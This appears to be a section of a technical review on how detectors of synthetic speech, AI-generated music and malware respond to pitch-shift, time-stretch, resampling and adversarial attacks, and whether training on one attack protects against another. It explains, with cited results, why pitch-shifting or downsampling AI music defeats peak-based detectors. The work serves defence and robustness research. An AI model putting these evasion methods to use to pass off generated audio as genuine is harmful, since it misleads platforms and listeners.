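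TD-PSOLA cuts the sound wave into short overlapping pieces, matched to the vibrations of the vocal cords, then moves the pieces closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it, all without an STFT. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Pitch-Synchronous Overlap-Add (PSOLA)* explains that such tools can change the pitch of a voice without changing its timbre or the speech sounds. So autotune changes the pitch, as pitch-shift does, but uses a different algorithm. Time-stretch leaves the pitch alone but uses the same algorithm as pitch-shift, and protection carried over between those two.

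Autotune also differs from pitch-shift in how far it moves the pitch, which weakens the comparison. Neighbouring notes of a C major scale are at most two semitones apart, so moving to the nearest one changes the pitch by no more than a semitone. Training on such small changes might not prepare a detector for a shift of five semitones. That would explain why autotune training didn't help against pitch-shift, but not why pitch-shift training, which presumably included small shifts, barely helped against autotune. Autotune was strong enough to disturb the detector, which accepted only 33.4% of autotuned genuine speech before retraining.

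The public detectors that Müller and colleagues tested without retraining mostly reacted to the phase vocoder and not to autotune. These are the percentages of genuine ASVspoof recordings that each accepted:

| Detector | Unaltered | Autotune | Pitch-shift | Time-stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PC-DARTS | 99 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| RawGAT-ST | 100 | 99 | 12 | 5 |
| RawNet2 | 100 | 96 | 19 | 14 |
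| WhisperDF | 92 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| W2V2 | 100 | 93 | 10 | 3 |
| LCNN | 99 | 96 | 81 | 94 |

LCNN is the exception. Its input is a compact summary of the strengths of different frequencies, without their phases. WhisperDF also receives no phase information, yet it rejected nearly all the shifted and stretched speech, so the harmful traces may not be only in the phases. What a detector learned in training seems to matter at least as much as its access to phase.

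A detector that depended on frequency would probably respond differently to pitch-shift and time-stretch. For example, some detectors of AI-generated music rely on spectral peaks at particular frequencies, and pitch-shift defeats them while time-stretch mostly does not.

### Can vocoder traces pass for signs of synthesis?

Many text-to-speech systems also end with a vocoder, but that kind generates a sound wave from a description of the speech, whereas a phase vocoder modifies an existing recording. The two may therefore leave different traces.

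Synthesis vocoders certainly leave recognisable traces. In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) generated Chinese speech with eight vocoders and trained classifiers to identify which one produced each recording. On 28,000 test recordings, the best classifier reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, of 99.99%. One of the eight was librosa's version of Griffin-Lim, which, like a phase vocoder, has to construct phases to go with a given set of strengths. The best classifier used the same kind of phase-free summary as LCNN, so a vocoder's traces are not confined to the phases. However, all the recordings were fake, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector would use the traces to tell fake speech from genuine.

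Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. They trained five small classifiers, each to recognise one typical flaw of synthetic speech, without using any synthetic speech. For the flaw "degraded phase", they computed the STFT of genuine recordings, discarded the phases and rebuilt the recordings from the magnitudes. The classifier learned to tell the rebuilt recordings from the originals. When tested on ASVspoof 2019 fakes made with a neural network and the WORLD vocoder, it separated them from genuine speech with an equal error rate of 6.24%. Another classifier, trained on genuine speech with its spectrum smoothed over time, had an equal error rate of 6.62% on the same fakes.

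A phase vocoder makes changes similar to both of these, since it builds new phases and mixes neighbouring frames. A detector trained on fakes could therefore plausibly mistake its output for synthetic speech. But Negroni and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a classifier trained on altered genuine speech recognises fakes, and they rebuilt the phases by another method. Their result shows that signal processing can reproduce a trace of synthesis. No one has tested whether librosa's phase vocoder does so, or whether the detector in *DeePen* responds to such a trace.

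Their classifier for unnatural pitch did much worse, with an equal error rate of 29.38%. This is weak evidence against pitch as a cue, because they tested the classifier on fakes from a different system and gave it only ten summary statistics of pitch. The classifiers for phase and smoothing also responded to many newer speech generators in two later collections, so these traces are not limited to the 2019 systems.

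Two members of that team, Xin Wang and Junichi Yamagishi, had earlier studied whether speech passed through vocoders can serve as fake examples when training a detector. Müller and colleagues cite that work as one way to extend training data, but don't connect it with their own result.

### What the detector may have learned

The retrained detector caught as many ordinary fakes as before, which suggests that the phase vocoder's traces differ at least somewhat from those of synthesis. If the two were identical, a detector that learned to accept the vocoder's traces should have started missing ordinary fakes.

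It may have had enough other cues to catch them. Or it may have learned to tell the phase vocoder's traces from a speech generator's, and to rely on other evidence when the vocoder's traces are present. Either way, the phase vocoder probably weakens that other evidence, since the retrained detector missed many of the altered fakes.

Pitch could still play a part indirectly, because pitch-shifting and time-stretching both change the number of vocal cord vibrations per syllable. A 0.2-second syllable at 200 Hz contains 40 vibrations. Raising it by four semitones gives about 50 in the same 0.2 seconds, and slowing it to 0.8 times normal speed gives 50 in 0.25 seconds. A detector that used this number would be vulnerable to both manipulations, but the number would be a poor cue because it varies at least as much between a low-voiced speaker and a high-voiced one.

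### Experiments that would decide

Four sets of altered recordings would separate these explanations. Each changes a different combination of the properties in question:

| Manipulation | Pitch | Vibrations per syllable | Phase vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch with librosa, then restore the original length with librosa | Same | Same | Yes |
| Stretch with TD-PSOLA | Same | Changed | No |
| Pitch-shift with TD-PSOLA, by up to 5 semitones | Changed | Changed | No |
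| Change the speed by resampling | Changed | Same | No |

A researcher would measure how much the detector already trained on librosa's pitch-shift improves over the baseline on each set. If it learned to tolerate the phase vocoder's traces, it should improve mainly on recordings that librosa stretched and then restored. If it learned to tolerate altered pitch, it should improve on resampled speech and on speech pitch-shifted with TD-PSOLA. Improvement on both TD-PSOLA sets, but not on resampled speech, would suggest that it learned to tolerate changes in the number of vibrations per syllable.

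Running librosa's phase vocoder at a rate of exactly 1 would not work as a control because it returns the original frames. Stretching at a rate of 0.8 and then at 1.25 would work, because it changes the frames but restores the original length. Two passes may leave stronger traces than one, so a single pass at a rate of 0.99, which changes the duration by only about 1%, would be a useful check.

Software for making the other sets already exists. The package described on PyPI can stretch speech by a constant factor and change its pitch, and the toolbox on the ISMIR page has several other stretching methods. Resampling at 0.8 to 1.2 times the original speed would shift the pitch by anywhere from 3.9 semitones down to 3.2 up, which is comparable to most of the shifts in *DeePen*.

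The untrained detector's accuracy on these sets would not be enough to show whether the algorithm or the change in pitch matters more. TD-PSOLA probably leaves traces of its own, as the low acceptance of autotuned speech suggests, so the detector might reject speech altered with it for reasons unrelated to pitch or the phase vocoder. Transfer between the sets is more informative. For example, training on large TD-PSOLA pitch-shifts would remove the difference in size that complicates the autotune comparison. If this training protected against autotune but not against librosa's pitch-shift, the algorithm would matter more than the change in pitch.

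## AI-music detectors: pitch-shift defeats them, time-stretch mostly does not

Nobody has established which cue the speech detectors tested by Müller and colleagues rely on, so any explanation of their transfer table has to be inferred from the results. For one published detector of AI-generated music, the cue is known, so we can predict how a manipulation should affect it. This detector uses only the narrow peaks of energy that many music generators leave at frequencies determined by their design. Pitch-shift moves these peaks and time-stretch does not, so the two should affect the detector very differently.

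### Two manipulations, two outcomes

Most music generators first compose a compact code for a piece, then use a decoder to turn the code into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained a detector to recognise the decoder. They took 25,000 recorded tracks and made a fake of each by compressing it into a code and rebuilding it with a decoder. The fakes had the same musical content as the originals, and the researchers saved both at the same bitrate, so the detector couldn't use genre or file format to tell them apart.

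The study used nine versions of four decoders. Encodec and DAC are neural codecs, networks that compress and rebuild sound. Musika is the decoder from the music generator of the same name. GriffinMel stores a coarse spectrogram and reconstructs the missing phases with the Griffin-Lim algorithm.

The detector is a small convolutional network that receives the strengths, but not the phases, of the frequencies in 0.8 seconds of sound. It classified 99.8% of the test material correctly and recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator that uses Encodec as its decoder.

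Afchar and colleagues then altered the test tracks without retraining the detector. They stretched them by up to 20% either way, or shifted their pitch by up to two semitones. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| | Unaltered | Time-stretch | Pitch-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine music | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Encodec (three versions) | 99.7 to 100 | 72.5 to 76.4 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| DAC (three versions) | 99.3 to 99.7 | 79.1 to 84.4 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
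| GriffinMel (two versions) | 99.8 to 100 | 72.2 to 83.4 | 97.5 to 99.3 |
| Musika | 100 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| Overall | 99.8 | 88.6 | 66.6 |

The overall figure weights genuine and fake music equally, so it understates the effect of both manipulations. The detector misses about 22% of fakes after time-stretching and two thirds after pitch-shifting, including nearly all of those from Encodec and DAC.

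A score of 1% is far below chance, and means the detector classified almost every pitch-shifted Encodec and DAC track as genuine. Afchar and colleagues infer that it detects traces of particular decoders and labels a track genuine when it finds none. Their other tests support this. The detector also missed many fakes after white noise or heavy compression, but it classified at least 99.3% of genuine music correctly under all eight manipulations they tried.

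The same difference appears with a commercial generator. Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, trained a similar network on songs from Suno v3.5. They averaged the percentage of genuine songs and the percentage of fakes that the detector classified correctly. This score was 97.4 on unaltered songs, 98.1 under time-stretch and 59.0 under pitch-shift. Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *Double Entendre*, report the same figures and add that they altered only the fakes. The drop under pitch-shift therefore comes entirely from missed fakes, and the scores imply that the network caught only about a fifth of the pitch-shifted ones.

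### Where the peaks come from

A decoder turns a slow stream of numbers into tens of thousands of sound samples per second, usually through several upsampling layers. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* that deconvolution, a common type of upsampling layer, creates peaks in the spectrum.

A deconvolution with stride $k$ produces $k$ output values for every input value. Mathematically, it inserts $k-1$ zeros after each input value and then passes the result through a short learned filter. The zeros cause the trouble. Signals inside a network usually have a large constant part, because layers add fixed offsets and often set negative values to zero. Suppose the input is simply the constant $c$. With a stride of 4, the sequence $c, c, c$ becomes $c, 0, 0, 0, c, 0, 0, 0, c, 0, 0, 0$, which pulses at a regular rate. For any stride,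 the value at output position $m$ is

$$v_m = \frac{c}{k}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n m}{k}\right)$$

because the cosines add up to $k$ when $m$ is a multiple of $k$ and cancel otherwise. Each term of the sum is a steady tone. If the layer receives $f_s$ values per second, it puts out $k f_s$, and tone $n$ completes $n/k$ of a cycle per output value, so its frequency is $n f_s$. Tones above half the output rate duplicate lower ones, which leaves peaks at

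$$f_n = n f_s, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, \lfloor k/2 \rfloor$$

For example, a layer that receives 6,000 values per second and has a stride of 8 outputs 48,000 per second. Its peaks are at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 Hz.

The learned filter could in principle cancel every peak except the one at zero, if it were as long as the stride and had equal weights. But a filter with only a few weights changes the spectrum gradually across frequencies, so training is unlikely to produce one that removes all the narrow peaks. Each further layer copies the existing peaks and adds its own. Encodec has four such layers with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, whose product is 320. That gives 161 peaks, or one every 150 Hz in the version that produces 48,000 samples per second.

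The derivation does not depend on the generator's training music. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* tests this by training DAC four times, twice on one music collection with different random starting points and once on each of two other collections. The peaks were in the same places every time, with slightly different heights.

The same paper builds a detector from the peaks. It averages the spectrum over the whole track so that the notes blur together, subtracts a smooth baseline, and feeds the remaining frequencies into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each one a weight. The detector was over 99% accurate on DAC, Encodec and Musika. But different architectures produce different peaks. After training on one version of the generator Udio, the detector caught only 39.8% of songs from a version it wasn't trained on.

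### What each manipulation does to the peaks

The example layer makes the predictions concrete. The table follows three of its peaks, in Hz:

| Manipulation | First peak | Second peak | Third peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Time-stretch to 0.8 times normal speed | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Resampling, to play 1.1 times as fast | 6,600 | 13,200 | 19,800 |
| Pitch-shift, two semitones up | 6,735 | 13,470 | 20,204 |

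Time-stretch preserves frequencies, so the peaks stay in place, though the processing may blur and weaken them. Resampling multiplies every frequency by the change in speed. Pitch-shift combines the two, so it can weaken the peaks and also multiplies their frequencies by $2^{n/12}$ for a shift of $n$ semitones. A detector with a fixed weight for 6,000 Hz then misses a peak that has moved away from that frequency.

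*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* predicts that resampling and pitch-shift will harm its detector, but leaves the test to later work. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MUSEBENCH*, after retraining the detector on music from ten generators. When they changed the pitch of fakes by one or two semitones and the speed by 10%, the detector missed 93.6% of them. It missed only 5.2% after a change in loudness, 6.4% after equalisation and between 7.7% and 12.3% after compression, none of which moves a peak. They always changed pitch and speed together, so we can't tell how much harm each did. A larger network called AST missed only 4.2% of the same altered fakes, so AI music must contain other cues that survive these changes.

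These results are for the published detector. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues explain in the code notes for *AI-Music Detection* that Deezer's working tool has other components and may perform quite differently.

"Resampling" can also mean converting a file to a lower sampling rate while keeping its speed and pitch. Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) found that converting files to 22,050 samples per second easily fooled a commercial detector. The conversion deletes everything above 11,025 Hz, which would remove two of the three peaks in the example table and leave the third at its original frequency.

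Whether the convolutional network in the first tests uses the peaks is less certain, since it learned its own cues during training. The evidence is good for Encodec and DAC, because the network almost always fails when the peaks move and usually succeeds when they don't. GriffinMel has no deconvolution layers, and its audible flaws are phase errors, which a pitch-shift wouldn't repair. Musika is harder to explain. The peak detector recognises it, but its pattern of peaks is less clear than those of DAC, Encodec and Suno.

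Time-stretch did more damage than pitch-shift for GriffinMel and Musika, which is odd if every pitch-shift includes a time-stretch. The settings may partly explain this, because a two-semitone shift needs a stretch of only about 12%, while the time-stretch test went up to 20%.

### A detector that ignores changes of speed

Speeding up a song is easy and common, so a detector that fails on sped-up songs is of limited use to a streaming service. One remedy is to augment the training data with tracks at many speeds. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) instead designed a detector whose score should stay the same when the speed changes.

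Their design uses a property of logarithms. If a track plays $\alpha$ times as fast, a peak at frequency $f$ moves to $\alpha f$, and

$$\log(\alpha f) = \log f + \log \alpha$$

Playing the example 1.1 times as fast moves the first peak by 600 Hz and the second by 1,200 Hz, but on a logarithmic frequency axis both move the same distance. Dugelay and colleagues divide each octave into 1,920 steps, so every peak moves 264 steps and the pattern shifts without changing shape.

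The detector learns one template of the pattern and compares it with the track's spectrum at every possible offset. If $z_k$ measures how well the two match at offset $k$, the score is

$$\sigma\Big(\max_k z_k + b\Big)$$

where $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Only the best match counts, wherever it occurs. The offset of the best match also reveals how much someone changed the speed, with an average error of 0.0004 on songs from Suno v5. That could help an investigator reconstruct the original track.

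Dugelay and colleagues report two measures of performance. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine track. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't depend on a decision threshold. F1 does, because it combines two quantities that change with the threshold. Precision $P$ is the share of tracks called fake that really are fake, and recall $R$ is the share of fakes that the detector catches:

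$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers trained and tested on 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 genuine tracks. In the altered sets, speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times normal. For comparison, they built their own version of the detector with a fixed weight for each frequency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fixed weights, AUC | Fixed weights, F1 | Sliding template, AUC | Sliding template, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
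| Unaltered | Unaltered | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed change | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.732 |
| Speed change | Speed change | 0.817 | 0.675 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Speed change | Unaltered | 0.946 | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Augmentation training improves the fixed-weight detector on altered songs, but it still does poorly on them and gets worse on unaltered ones. This is probably because it cannot represent a pattern that can start anywhere on the frequency axis. When the peaks may fall on almost any frequency, no single frequency is good evidence of a fake. Even a 0.1% increase in speed, which no listener would notice, moves a peak at 12,000 Hz by 12 Hz. That is more than four times the resolution of the spectra in this study, which is about 2.7 Hz before conversion to the logarithmic axis.

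The sliding template ranks altered songs almost perfectly, as measured by AUC, without having trained on any. Its F1 is much lower, at 0.732, but training on speed changes raises F1 to 0.986. Precision was already 0.993 before this training, so the formula for F1 implies that recall rose from 58% to 98%. Most of the separation between fakes and genuine tracks comes from the design, and the training mainly brings the scores of altered fakes back above the threshold.

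The invariance would have kept those scores from falling at all if the detector examined an unlimited range of frequencies, but it examines only 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. At 1.4 times normal speed, a peak at 12,000 Hz moves to 16,800 Hz, outside that range, while peaks from below 5,000 Hz move into the range and have no place in the template.

A detector can also avoid the problem by using a cue that both manipulations barely affect. Frohmann and colleagues transcribed each song's lyrics and trained a classifier on the text. Its average score was 90.7 on unaltered songs, 90.0 under time-stretch and 89.7 under pitch-shift. However, the classifier detects AI-written lyrics, whoever performs them, so it does much worse when only the music is AI-generated. When *Double Entendre* tests it on genuine songs and on songs Suno generated from human lyrics, it scores 64.9, where guessing would score 50.

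### Good ranking, few fakes caught

Dugelay and colleagues also tested the sliding template on pitch-shifted songs after training it on speed changes. The resampling in a pitch-shift is a change of speed, so the design should handle it. The design may not handle the time-stretch, which can weaken the peaks.

On Suno v5, the AUC was 0.963 but the F1 was only 0.279. Precision was 0.987, so recall was about 16%. AUC can be high while F1 is low if the detector ranks fakes above genuine tracks but scores most of the fakes below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, four genuine tracks all score below 0.2, and four pitch-shifted fakes score 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Every fake scores higher than every genuine track, so the AUC is 1. But the detector catches only one of the four fakes, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four and raise F1 to 1.

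The scores of the pitch-shifted Suno songs seem to have fallen in much the same way. Dugelay and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or retraining on pitch-shifted songs. Either would require labelled examples of such songs, so a defender would have to anticipate the attack.

On another generator, Udio, the detector's AUC is lower than on Suno v5, at 0.811, but its F1 is higher, at 0.707. It caught about 66% of the pitch-shifted Udio songs, but with a precision of 0.767, nearly a quarter of the tracks it called fake were genuine. The scores of fake and genuine tracks overlap, so no threshold would separate them well. Someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that the detector handles Udio better, although it ranks Suno songs far more accurately.

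The experiment suggests that training a detector on speed changes can also protect it against pitch-shift. It doesn't show how much, because Dugelay and colleagues don't report pitch-shift results for the same detector trained only on unaltered songs.

### The opposite error, and a different forecast for transfer

Pitch-shift and time-stretch made the speech detectors call genuine recordings fake. Music detectors still recognize genuine tracks after pitch-shifting, but they also call fakes genuine, because the shift displaces the evidence they rely on. A forger therefore has more to gain from pitch-shifting an AI-generated song than from pitch-shifting synthetic speech.

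The direction of the error also affects what a detector must learn in retraining. A speech detector must learn to accept genuine recordings it used to reject, while a music detector must learn to find peaks that have moved or faded.

Pitch-shift and time-stretch both use a phase vocoder, which is probably what harms speech detectors. A music detector that relies on spectral peaks is harmed most by resampling, which pitch-shift includes and time-stretch doesn't. Time-stretched fakes have weaker peaks at the usual frequencies, so training on them wouldn't help such a detector once a pitch-shift has moved the peaks. Training on pitch-shifted fakes could transfer better. Their peaks are both displaced and weakened, so a detector with a sliding template that was trained on them should also cope with time-stretch.

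None of these studies trained a music detector on one of the two manipulations and tested it on the other, so this remains a forecast. Afchar and colleagues mention that further training on the manipulations reliably restored their network's accuracy, but they give no separate figures. If the forecast is right, the cue a detector uses determines whether training on one manipulation can replace training on the other.

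## Attacks on different representations of the input: voice and malware detectors

In the experiments so far, the training and test manipulations both changed the recording itself. A defender can also train on one representation of the input while the attacker manipulates another. For a voice detector, the two representations may be the sound wave and its spectrum. For a malware scanner, they are the program and its features, the numbers that the scanner computes from the program. Protection carried over from one representation to the other in one study of a voice detector, but not in a study of malware detectors.

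*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. Let $z$ be an object, such as a program, and $\phi(z)$ its features. A feature-space attack changes the features directly, so the model receives $\phi(z)+\delta$. A problem-space attack applies a transformation $T$ to the object, which must still work afterwards, and the model receives $\phi(T(z))$. A feature-space attack gives the attacker a usable object only if the altered features can be turned back into one.

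### Adversarial training on part of the spectrum

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, introduced frequency-selective adversarial training, or F-SAT. Their detector, RawNet3, takes the sound wave as input, but the training attack changes the spectrum:

1. Compute the STFT of a training recording and separate the strengths of the frequencies, or magnitudes, from the phases.
2. Use two PGD steps to find a small change to the magnitudes between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz that raises the detector's loss.
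3. Combine the new magnitudes with the old phases and convert the result back into sound.
4. Update the detector on both the original and the altered recording, giving the altered one a tenth of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues chose this band because RawNet3 depended on it. They filtered out the low frequencies up to higher and higher cutoffs. Accuracy on genuine speech did not start to fall sharply until the cutoff reached about 4,000 Hz, and accuracy on fakes held up until about 6,000 Hz. The high frequencies were also easy to attack. Changing only those between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz cut the share of fakes RawNet3 caught from 75.9% to 12.3%. Deleting the high frequencies would not help, because the low ones contain too little evidence for a good detector.

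The training data contained about 1.3 million recordings, roughly half of them fake. The test set had about 6,000, including fakes from speech generators absent from the training data. The waveform attack could change each sample of the sound wave by at most 0.0001, and the spectral attack could change each magnitude by at most 0.001. Both changes are very faint, since the recording had on average about 700,000 times the energy of the waveform change and 7 million times that of the spectral change.

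Zhang and colleagues computed the attacks separately for each detector, with full access to its weights, so the gains don't come from reusing attacks made for an older model. The table gives the percentages of genuine and fake recordings that each detector classified correctly. The spectral results are averages over attacks on four bands, from 6,000–8,000 Hz to the full range.

| Training | Unaltered, genuine / fake | Waveform attack, genuine / fake | Spectral attack, genuine / fake |
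|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 / 75.9 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| Augmentation | 97.6 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| Augmentation and waveform attacks | 94.7 / 82.5 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| Augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

The augmentation consisted of random manipulations such as noise and filtering. Compared with augmentation alone, F-SAT raised average accuracy by 32.3 percentage points against spectral attacks and by 18.7 against waveform attacks, which it was not trained on. The paper's introduction gives these improvements as 30.4% and 18.3%, which are also percentage points and match the slightly different results in the preprint by Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024).

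Matched training, which added waveform attacks to the training, lowered average accuracy against those attacks from 70.4% to 49.8%. A gain ratio would be meaningless here because its denominator is negative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disturb too many of the features that separate real from fake speech.

The training procedure may be at fault, though. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) trained a smaller detector on three kinds of waveform attack. Its average equal error rate under attack fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, while its error rate on unaltered recordings rose from 2.3% to 8.8%. They started from an already trained detector because training from scratch had not converged. F-SAT did better than one failed attempt at waveform training, but that doesn't show it would beat a well-executed one.

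F-SAT also protects against a stronger attack. The main results use only two attack steps, which is few for PGD. With five, average accuracy under the waveform attack was 73.8% with F-SAT and 38.4% with augmentation alone, so F-SAT's gain over augmentation grew to 35.4 points. Augmentation alone looked like a defence only against the weaker attack. It raised accuracy from 50.7% to 70.4% under two steps, but under five steps the augmented detector did worse than the ordinary one, which scored 46.4%.

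### Why a small change to the wave is a small change to the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues explain the transfer by noting that waveform attacks often add high frequencies, which F-SAT covers. The mathematics of the STFT suggests another reason, which they do not give.

The STFT is linear, because it only multiplies samples by fixed numbers and adds them up. If $S$ denotes the STFT, $x$ the recording and $\delta$ the attacker's change, then

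$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + S(\delta)$$

The change in the spectrum is simply the spectrum of the change. Parseval's theorem, which equates the energy of a signal with that of its spectrum up to a constant, then gives its size. Write $D_{m,k}$ for the value of $S(\delta)$ in frame $m$ at frequency $k$. Each frame has $N$ samples, and the STFT multiplies them by a window that fades out at the edges. If the overlapping windows give every sample the same total squared weight $C$, then

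$$\sum_{m,k} |D_{m,k}|^2 = N\,C \sum_n \delta_n^2$$

An attacker limited to a small change in the wave can therefore make only a small change in the spectrum. The same limit applies to the magnitudes, since $\big||X+D|-|X|\big| \le |D|$ for any spectral value $X$ and any change $D$ to it.

Converting an edited spectrum back into a recording is nearly as simple. Neighbouring frames overlap and must match where they do, so an edited spectrum may not be the STFT of any recording. The usual inverse STFT then returns the recording whose STFT is closest to the edited spectrum. This can reduce the size of the change but not increase it.

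A bounded change to the waveform can still differ from the changes used in training. If an attacker moves every sample by 0.0001, up or down at random, each spectral value typically changes by about 0.0014 with a common bell-shaped window of 512 samples. A pure tone with a peak of 0.0001 has half the energy but changes the value at its own frequency by about 0.0128. F-SAT training used a limit of 0.005, which covers the random change but not the tone if it applies on the same scale. A waveform attack can also alter phases and frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which F-SAT does not change.

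F-SAT is weaker outside its training band. Under five-step spectral attacks, the F-SAT detector was right 94.8% of the time when the attack stayed between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, but only 66.6% when it could use the whole frequency range. Still, a detector trained with augmentation alone was right only 11.2% of the time against the full-range attack.

Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on other bands. The last two columns average accuracy on genuine and fake recordings, in percent:

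| Band attacked in training | Unaltered fakes caught | Waveform attack | Spectral attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.7 | 70.4 | 60.2 |
| 0–8,000 Hz | 81.8 | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| 2,000–8,000 Hz | 89.6 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| 4,000–8,000 Hz | 96.4 | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 97.4 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

All four bands protected about equally well against waveform attacks. This fits both explanations of the transfer, since every band includes the highest frequencies. Leaving out the low frequencies mainly helped the detector keep catching unaltered fakes.

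Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, found a similar advantage for the high band with a different detector. The detector uses a log-mel spectrogram, a compact spectrum that merges neighbouring frequencies and discards phases. Adversarial training on 4,000–8,000 Hz lowered the equal error rate on unaltered speech from 1.19% to 0.91%. Training on the full range gave 1.15%, and on the lower half 1.28%.

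They then attacked only the frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which the training had not altered. The original detector's equal error rate rose to 22.1%, but their full system's rose only to 7.9%. Parseval's theorem cannot explain this protection, because changes in one band do not resemble changes in another. The training may have made the detector less sensitive to small changes in general. But the full system also had a new component that compresses the audio features by different amounts for different recordings, which may account for some of the protection.

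### Equal energy does not mean equal damage

Parseval's theorem limits the energy of a change, but two changes with the same energy may disturb different cues. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. It compares waveform and spectral attacks on AASIST, which separates real from fake speech, and on three detectors that identify which vocoder produced a fake. An attack on a vocoder detector succeeds if the detector names the wrong vocoder.

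The researchers computed each attack against AASIST and then tried it on all four detectors. These are the percentages of successful attacks with PGD:

| Attack | AASIST | ResNet | LCNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 34.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| Spectral | 39.5 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The spectral and waveform attacks did similar damage to AASIST and ResNet, but the spectral attack almost never fooled the other two detectors. It added about 160 times as much energy to the recordings as the waveform attack did, so faintness does not explain the failure. The study attributes the difference to the detectors' inputs. ResNet and LCNN both receive compact summaries of the spectrum, but only ResNet's uses evenly spaced frequencies.

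These results concern transfer between models, since nobody retrained a detector. They still suggest a limit to F-SAT's protection, because a waveform attack may disturb cues that even a much larger spectral attack leaves intact. Training on spectral attacks may therefore fail to protect those cues.

### Malware detectors trained on pixels or on programs

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested transfer between features and objects in both directions. Their detector converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a network originally trained on photographs. Because malware changes quickly, the detector adapts every month, using examples from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled programs from the current month. The researchers then tested it on the next month's malware, for five test months from August to December 2024.

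One attack, PGD, changed the pixels by up to 2 or 8 of their 255 brightness steps. It had full access to the detector but produced no working programs. The other, MalGuise, changed the program itself by rerouting some function calls through added code that doesn't affect what the program does. It used only the detector's score.

For each attack, some detectors trained on altered versions of only the current month's data, and others also trained on altered versions of the older data. PGD was used at two strengths, so there were eight defended detectors in total, plus one undefended detector.

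To compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rate, Li and colleagues set each detector's decision threshold so that it would flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless programs. They attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught before the attack, which left between 54 and 541 programs per test. The table shows averages over months and thresholds, and the ranges cover the different versions of PGD training.

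| Trained on | Stronger PGD, success (%) | MalGuise, success (%) | Unaltered malware caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| Weaker PGD | 75.9–99.9 | 11.6–15.0 | 66.6–69.0 |
| Stronger PGD | 12.1–79.5 | 10.2–14.8 | 57.5–60.1 |
| MalGuise, current month | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, current month and older data | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD. Even the weaker PGD attack, not shown in the table, succeeded every time. The effect of PGD training on MalGuise's success rate ranged from a 2.7-point fall to a 2.1-point rise. Matched training on the current month lowered the rate by 7.8 points, so the gain ratio lies between −0.27 and 0.35. The small differences from PGD training may be chance, because the results for PGD-trained detectors varied widely from month to month, with standard deviations of 7 to 14 points.

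Both tests could have missed some transfer. MalGuise rarely fooled even the undefended detector, which left little room for improvement. Against another detector, MalConv, its success rate exceeded 90%. PGD always succeeded, so it may have been strong enough to hide partial protection that a weaker attack might have revealed.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the shape of the changes. PGD changes every pixel a little, while MalGuise concentrates its changes in a few places. The size of the changes also matters. Among detectors trained on a weaker PGD attack, the best stopped 96.8% of those attacks but only 24.1% of stronger PGD attacks. Because protection can fail within a single attack family, the failure between PGD and MalGuise may not be due to their different representations.

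### Does it matter whether features can be turned back into an object?

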